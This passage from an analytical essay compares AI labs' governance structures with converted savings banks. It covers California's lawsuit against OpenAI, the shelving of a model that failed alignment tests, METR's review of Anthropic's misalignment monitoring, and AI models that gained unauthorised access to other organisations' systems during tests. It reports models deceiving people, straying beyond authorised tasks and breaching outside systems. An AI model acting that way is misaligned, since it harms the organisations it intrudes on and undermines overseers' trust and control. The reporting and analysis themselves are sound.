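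The possible fines are small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, though the court could count them differently. The larger threats to OpenAI are an order to change its practices and the loss of any profits from them. The case is the first serious test of the attorneys general as an outside check. Bonta began investigating within two months of the breach becoming public and sued about ten weeks later, which was faster than the regulators of the converted lenders acted. But he acted after the harm, and used consumer protection and public nuisance law, which apply to companies of any legal form.

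### Models released and held back

By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group thinks this may have broken SB 53. If it did, OpenAI failed to follow even the rules that carry legal penalties. The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

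OpenAI then held back the next model. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman called for global standards on September 23 and told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Five days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

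OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release on safety grounds is the strongest single piece of evidence against the forecast. OpenAI had uncapped investors at the time and was reportedly preparing for a stock market listing. Bradford & Bingley's managers faced a similar choice in 2007 and chose to expand.

The decision may have hurt OpenAI's business less than it appears. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for an improvement. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and releasing it three months after the Hugging Face breach would have been commercially risky. In the theory of risk-shifting, owners with a valuable franchise avoid gambles that could destroy it, which is enough to explain this decision without the mission lock. A model that customers want but that mainly endangers other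 people would be a harder test of the lock.

### Outside judgments of Anthropic

On October 20, 2026, a month before the listing, METR published the most detailed outside assessment of Anthropic, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

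METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

This resembles a lender whose loans have performed well in a rising market. Low losses are weak evidence of good lending standards until conditions change. If METR is right, Anthropic's models will become more dangerous as they become more capable, unless its safeguards improve at least as fast. The review contains no indication that the approaching listing weakened those safeguards, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see and criticise material it had withheld from the public.

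On November 18, the day before trading began, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was much harsher. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

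The statement's broad support makes it hard to interpret, because someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless and someone who thinks it exaggerates the dangers could both sign. The charge of inconsistency is also compatible with the argument that a careful lab should stay in the lead, which Anthropic's founders could have made at any point since 2021. So the statement shows that many informed people have lost trust in Anthropic, but it adds little evidence about how the company's conduct changed.

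### Labs without a mission lock

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI provide a rough comparison because none has a body like OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's LTBT. All three have mission statements, and *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) places Google DeepMind's promise to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit beside very similar language from OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs therefore differ less in the wording of their missions than in who can enforce them.

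Semafor reports that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, which are not mission-locked, also announced large increases in capital spending in 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after the companies accidentally tested them without proper isolation. It considers OpenAI's breach arguably the most serious of the three. OpenAI had recently restructured and Anthropic was about to list, but Meta had been an ordinary listed company for years, so such breaches can happen without a conversion.

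Mission-locked labs score slightly higher in comparative ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Between the July and December 2025 editions, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and Meta and xAI at D. OpenAI restructured only about five weeks before the second edition, so these grades are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the conversion's effect. The institute also has strong views, and its president, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic.

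Mission locks may explain little of the gap between the labs that have them and the labs that don't. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to create a lock and to spend money on safety, just as managers who liked risk were more likely to convert a New England savings bank. Google DeepMind's grade was also much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, which suggests that a lab's culture or staff can matter a good deal even without a special legal structure.

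A larger difference would not settle the question either. If conversion had no effect, a ranking of all five labs by how much their safety practices had worsened would still place OpenAI and Anthropic as the worst two 10% of the time, because there are ten ways to choose two labs from five. Even this ranking, the least favorable to them possible, would therefore not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

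The choice of starting date can also reverse the result. Critics list four safety teams that OpenAI disbanded over roughly two years, starting with Superalignment in 2024, but the company's restructuring did not take effect until October 2025. Anthropic's looser policy on pausing counts as a change before conversion if conversion is dated from the listing, but as a consequence of conversion if it is dated from when the company began preparing to list.

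Labs in 2026 were running many more AI agents than two years earlier, and those agents were much better at breaking into computer systems. The number of serious incidents could therefore rise even at a lab that had become more careful. Researchers could compare converted lenders with mutual ones that made similar loans in the same housing market, but no lab with an unchanged mission lock was building comparable models in 2026.
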